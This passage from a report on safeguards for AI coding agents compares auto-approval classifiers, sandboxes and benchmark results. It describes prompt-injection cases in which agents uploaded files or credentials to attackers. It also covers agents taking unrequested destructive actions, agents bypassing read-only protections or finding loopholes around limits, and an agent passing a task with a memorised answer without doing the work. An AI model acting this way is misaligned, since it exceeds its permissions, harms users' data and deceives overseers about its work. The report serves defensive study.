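Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as severe as harm to a production system, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so if the safety systems flagged more minor incidents in one mode, its percentage would fall without any improvement in safety.

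The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands got past it. He also asked for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Absolute prohibitions and better information

Since the first release, Anthropic has divided the block rules into two kinds. According to its current documentation, the classifier first applies absolute prohibitions, which neither an exception nor the user's consent can override. The built-in prohibition forbids sending code or secrets to an unapproved outside destination. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. This rule blocks some legitimate work, but the classifier no longer has to judge whether the user consented in cases where a mistake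 could expose a company's secrets.

Exceptions and explicit consent can override the other rules, but the consent has to be specific. A user can authorise a force-push by writing "force-push this branch", but not by writing "clean up the repo" or even "you can force-push", which doesn't name the branch. A user can also add a limit during a conversation, such as "don't push". The classifier rereads the conversation at each check, so this limit can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long conversation and drops the message. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

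Other changes give the classifier new facts. It now checks whether a push would send code to a public, private or trusted destination. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks whether there is any and gives the classifier the result. One new rule blocks the deletion of a folder if the command identifies it only by a variable whose value the classifier cannot find. Another blocks commands to a shared computing cluster that would affect other users' jobs, much like the mistakes in Ji and colleagues' test. Their results date from April, and the classifier's default model has since changed from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, so the current miss rate on such tasks may be different.

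Some of these changes followed a two-week exercise in which Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, its miss rate on these cases fell from 12% to 7%. On a set that Anthropic never had access to, the updated classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught.

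Anthropic has also relaxed some rules. The March version was meant to block direct pushes to a project's main branch, but auto mode now allows them by default unless their content breaks another rule.

### Similar features from OpenAI and Cursor

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparable feature in OpenAI's Codex. Codex runs most actions inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only requests to go beyond it. In an illustration based on OpenAI's use, 720 of 10,000 actions needed review, and the reviewer refused seven. Codex found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

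The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented overeager actions, but this figure is not directly comparable with Anthropic's results on real ones. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the feature does not guarantee security. Testers found ways to mislead it, and it never reviews what an agent does inside the sandbox.

The code editor Cursor also uses a classifier, a small model that can open project files before it decides. For example, it can read a script that the agent tries to run, while Claude Code's classifier may not have the script's contents. But project files may also contain text written to mislead the classifier, a risk that Anthropic reduces by withholding tool results from its own. According to Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Cursor's classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats include at least one interruption. According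 to Cursor's *Run Modes*, if the agent still considers a blocked action justified, Cursor asks the user to approve it.

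## Limits set by the operating system and what they cost

Engineers can restrict an agent with a sandbox, a set of restrictions that the operating system applies to every program the agent starts. It may prevent the agent from changing files outside one folder, reaching most websites or acting as the computer's administrator, whatever command the agent uses. The operating system can enforce these restrictions without judging the agent's actions, whereas a classifier has to judge every action it reviews and gets some wrong.

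### Why a different command does not help

To change a file, a program has to send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, which rejects the request if the program lacks the necessary rights. Any program started by another inherits its restrictions. If a file agent may write only to its project folder, neither `rm -rf` nor a Python script can delete the user's documents folder, because both have to make the same kind of request. The kernel does not need to predict what the script will do, so Rice's theorem is no obstacle.

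Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, the documentation for Claude Code's sandbox, describes typical defaults. Commands may write only inside the project folder but may read nearly everything on the computer unless someone blocks access to a path. They reach the internet through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that connects only to approved domains.

In an exercise in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), the reader forbids Claude Code from reading a file of secrets. The rule blocks the agent's own file-reading tool, but a script that the reader approves can still open the file and print its contents. Once the reader turns on the sandbox, the script fails too.

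Roy, who wanted to let a compiler but not an agent read certain files, classified fifteen ways for the agent to get at them:

| What stops the agent | Number of ways |
|---|---|
| Both the sandbox and the text rules | 2 |
| The sandbox only | 7 |
| The text rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

Roy tried only two of the fifteen cases and worked out most of these results from documentation. The rules alone covered one case, the agent's built-in file-reading tool, which runs outside the sandbox. The uncovered cases included the compiler, which must read the files to build the program but can also print them, and the project's version history, which holds another copy.

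### Harm within the limits

A sandbox restricts which resources a program can use, but not what it uses them for, so an agent allowed to write to the project folder can also delete everything in it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw, reported by an outside party, in Claude Cowork, the company's agent for office work. A file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy let the upload through because it went to Anthropic's own address, which the product must reach to work. Anthropic now thinks of each approved domain as a "capability grant", since approving it permits everything a program can do there. The company changed the proxy to accept only requests that carry the session's own key.

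Operating system limits ignore the purpose of an action, which can also be an advantage. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an Anthropic employee into pasting in a prompt that told Claude Code to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude Code did so in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier would have had little basis for blocking the upload, because the instruction came from the user, but a limit on network access would have blocked it anyway.

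Sometimes a single step contains both the harmless use and the harmful one. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to install a software package, and the installation triggered a hidden upload to an attacker. Blocking network access in Claude Code reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero, but it also prevented the installation, and the agent's work passed 76% of the checks instead of 96%.

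Their benchmark, HarnessSecurity-Bench, compares several such settings:

| Setting | Attack success, off → on | Checks passed, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| No unapproved network access | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| Access only to permitted folders | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |

Of the 162 checks lost to the network limit, 161 were for work that needed the network. Limiting the agent to certain folders caused no losses because the tasks needed no other folders. The folder limit stopped every attack in Codex and gptme but almost none in Claude Code and Qwen Code, so readers can't reliably tell from a setting's name what it prevents.

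These percentages count individual checks, not finished tasks. They come from one language model tested on only two to four tasks per setting, and the researchers designed those tasks to include attacks.

### Twelve agents under three policies

For the effect on ordinary work, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, provide better evidence. Their test, Boundary-Bench, adds operating-system limits to the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a standard benchmark in which coding agents build programs, repair code and configure servers. They ran twelve agents, each a language model with its harness, three times on every task under each of three policies:

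- **Open:** the agent is the computer's administrator and can write to any folder and reach any website.
- **Ordinary user:** the agent has no administrator rights and cannot regain them.
- **Strict:** in addition, no program that the agent starts can gain extra rights, and the agent can write only to its working, temporary and cache folders and reach only 205 approved domains, mostly sites that programmers use.

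Nobody told the agents about the limits. They encountered them only as ordinary error messages, such as "read-only file system".

Under the strict policy, every agent completed fewer tasks and cost more to run. Success fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and costs rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. The table shows four of the twelve, with the change from the open policy to the strict one:

| Model | Success | Cost of attempting all 89 tasks | Cost per solved task |
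|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% → 74.2% | $45.59 → $58.88 | $0.61 → $0.89 |
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% → 74.9% | $46.20 → $123.49 | $0.63 → $1.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% → 55.1% | $113.89 → $138.21 | $1.74 → $2.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% → 53.9% | $13.28 → $15.41 | $0.21 → $0.32 |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, but its costs rose the most. Luna's total bill rose the least, by 16%, but it solved fewer tasks, so its cost per solved task rose by about 55%.

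The agents differ enough to matter, but with three attempts per task, small differences are weak evidence. The results also depend on both the model and its harness. Even under the open policy, Luna solved 71.9% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex but only 34.5% in Grok Build, xAI's harness. All of the evidence comes from one benchmark, so the restrictions could hurt performance more or less on other kinds of work.

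### Impossible tasks and blocked solutions

Seven of the 89 tasks are impossible under the strict policy. Six require the agent to put files in places that the policy makes read-only, and one requires a file from a blocked website. To make these tasks possible, the owner has to change the task or the policy.

The researchers showed that the other 82 tasks were still possible under the strict policy by solving each one. The benchmark's reference solutions still worked for 50 of them. The researchers had to write new solutions for the remaining 32, usually because the original ones installed software for the whole system or downloaded something from an unapproved site.

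They also found five tests that could reject good work. One task asked for a working copy of SQLite, a database program. Agents built it in a folder they could write to, but the test searched only the standard locations, so all 36 attempts under the strict policy failed. After the researchers corrected the test, 80.6% passed.

With the tests corrected, success on the 82 possible tasks fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of the loss fell on the 32 tasks whose usual solution no longer worked:

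| Tasks | Success, open policy | Success, strict policy | Average cost under the strict policy, relative to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 whose reference solution still works | 73.8% | 71.8% | 1.14 times |
| 32 whose reference solution is blocked | 70.3% | 54.5% | 2.59 times |

The 32 tasks accounted for 83.5% of the additional failures. Without the limits, they were about as easy as the other 50, so difficulty does not explain the gap. An agent can often carry out the usual solution quickly, but when a limit blocks that solution, the agent has to discover the obstacle and devise another.

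This lets a company partly predict, before running any agent, how much a policy will reduce agents' usefulness. It could take the scripts its staff already use for common jobs, run them under the proposed limits and see which ones fail. Agents will probably struggle with those jobs. A failed script does not show whether a job has become impossible or only harder, so someone has to look for another solution, as the researchers did for each of the 32 tasks. The method also needs a known solution to start from, which a company may not have for new work.

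Most of the drop on the 82 tasks came from the loss of administrator rights, which alone reduced success from 72.5% to 66.9%. The strict policy's other limits reduced it by a further 1.8 points. Those limits could have a larger effect on an agent with administrator rights, because they partly overlap with the limits on an ordinary user, who already cannot write to most system folders. A developer whose agent runs without administrator rights already sees much of this drop in completed tasks.

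### What agents did when blocked

On the 82 possible tasks, few runs failed because the agent stopped early, 2.4% under the open policy and 2.7% under the strict one. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%. Successful runs under the strict policy used 26% more tokens than successful runs by the same agent on the same task under the open policy.

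To find out what the money was spent on, the researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks under each of these policies. Under the strict policy, the agent's success rate stayed at about 84% when it had to build a compiler, but fell from 90% to 29% when it had to train an image classifier. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks. After reading all 200 runs under the strict policy, the researchers attributed 97% of the cost change to the agent creating another way to reach the goal, such as by building programming tools from source code or finding substitute data. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

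Agents also ran into the same limit repeatedly. A third of the strict-policy runs with complete records had at least one refusal. Runs with network refusals averaged 10.5 of them, compared with 1.4 refusals in runs that were refused administrator rights and one in runs that were refused when writing to a read-only folder. Some of the network attempts came from installation programs that retry automatically, so the network average overstates how often the models chose to try again.

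Clearer refusals might save some of this effort. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which tests a gate on tool calls, found that explaining each refusal reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 across five models. Agents later carried out 9.1% of refused actions properly, up from 5.5%. Boundary-Bench gave no explanations, so a company that describes its limits to the agent might see smaller losses.

One of the seven impossible tasks still produced apparent successes. The agent had to count the tokens in a dataset on the blocked website, and 13 runs passed by submitting the right number. In one run the researchers describe, the agent had neither obtained the data nor counted anything. The model may have memorised the answer in training. An owner who checked only the answer would not have noticed that the agent had skipped the work.

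### A legitimate alternative or a loophole

When a limit blocks an agent, finding another way to do the job is useful if the new way respects the reason for the limit. Otherwise, the agent is exploiting a loophole, as the idea of a nearest unblocked strategy would predict. The same action can be a useful alternative or a loophole, depending on what the owner wanted.

In Boundary-Bench, the strict policy blocks Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, but one task needs a model from there. The researchers' own solution downloads an identical copy from Amazon's cloud storage, which the policy allows. This would be a sensible alternative if a company had left Hugging Face off its list of allowed sites simply because nobody had asked for it, but it would defeat the purpose of the block if the company did not trust the models there.

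The benchmark cannot count loophole actions because its policy does not specify what each limit is meant to protect. It records whether the agent completed the task and what resources it used, but not whether it leaked data or caused damage. Davidovich and colleagues describe their results as a measure of the overhead the policies impose, not of how well they provide security. The 97% figure could therefore include any mix of harmless ingenuity and evasion.

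Lim and Neo (2026) looked for evasion directly in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. They took 100 real coding sessions and had a second model continue each one, writing both the user's messages and the computer's responses. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file that the simulated computer reported was read-only. Some agents then tried to make the file writable or to change it by another route. GPT-5.6 Terra did this most often of the three models tested. When the project's standing instructions prohibited bypassing the protection, Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped trying to bypass it entirely, but Kimi K3 still did so in some sessions.

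An agent cannot tell from an error message alone whether the owner locked a file on purpose or set its permissions by mistake. Stating the reason for a limit can therefore prevent some evasion, though it did not prevent all of it in this experiment. A real operating system would have refused some of the attempts, so the experiment shows what the agents were prepared to try, not how much they could have achieved.

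### Keeping the limits usable

Anthropic calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Docker, a common tool for running programs in separate containers, does not work inside Claude Code's sandbox. Anthropic suggests exempting Docker commands, but they then run without the sandbox's limits. Anthropic also warns that approving a broad domain such as GitHub's can let data leave the sandbox.

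When the sandbox makes a command fail, Claude Code may ask the user for permission to run the command outside the sandbox. This lets legitimate work continue, but it brings back the approval prompts that users tend to accept without much thought. An administrator can turn this option off. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it.

In return, users see fewer permission prompts, because commands can run inside the sandbox without individual approval. Anthropic reports that the sandbox reduced these prompts by 84%. The limits still have to allow what the work requires, as Jing found when a sandbox refused changes to a temporary folder even though the agent's gate had allowed them.

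Boundary-Bench leaves out this maintenance. Its reference solutions used 30 outside domains, and the researchers deliberately did not add the 21 that were missing from the approved list. A company would probably approve some of them after its agents began to fail. That would recover part of the lost work, but someone would have to decide on each request, and every approved domain would give an agent or an attacker another place to send data.
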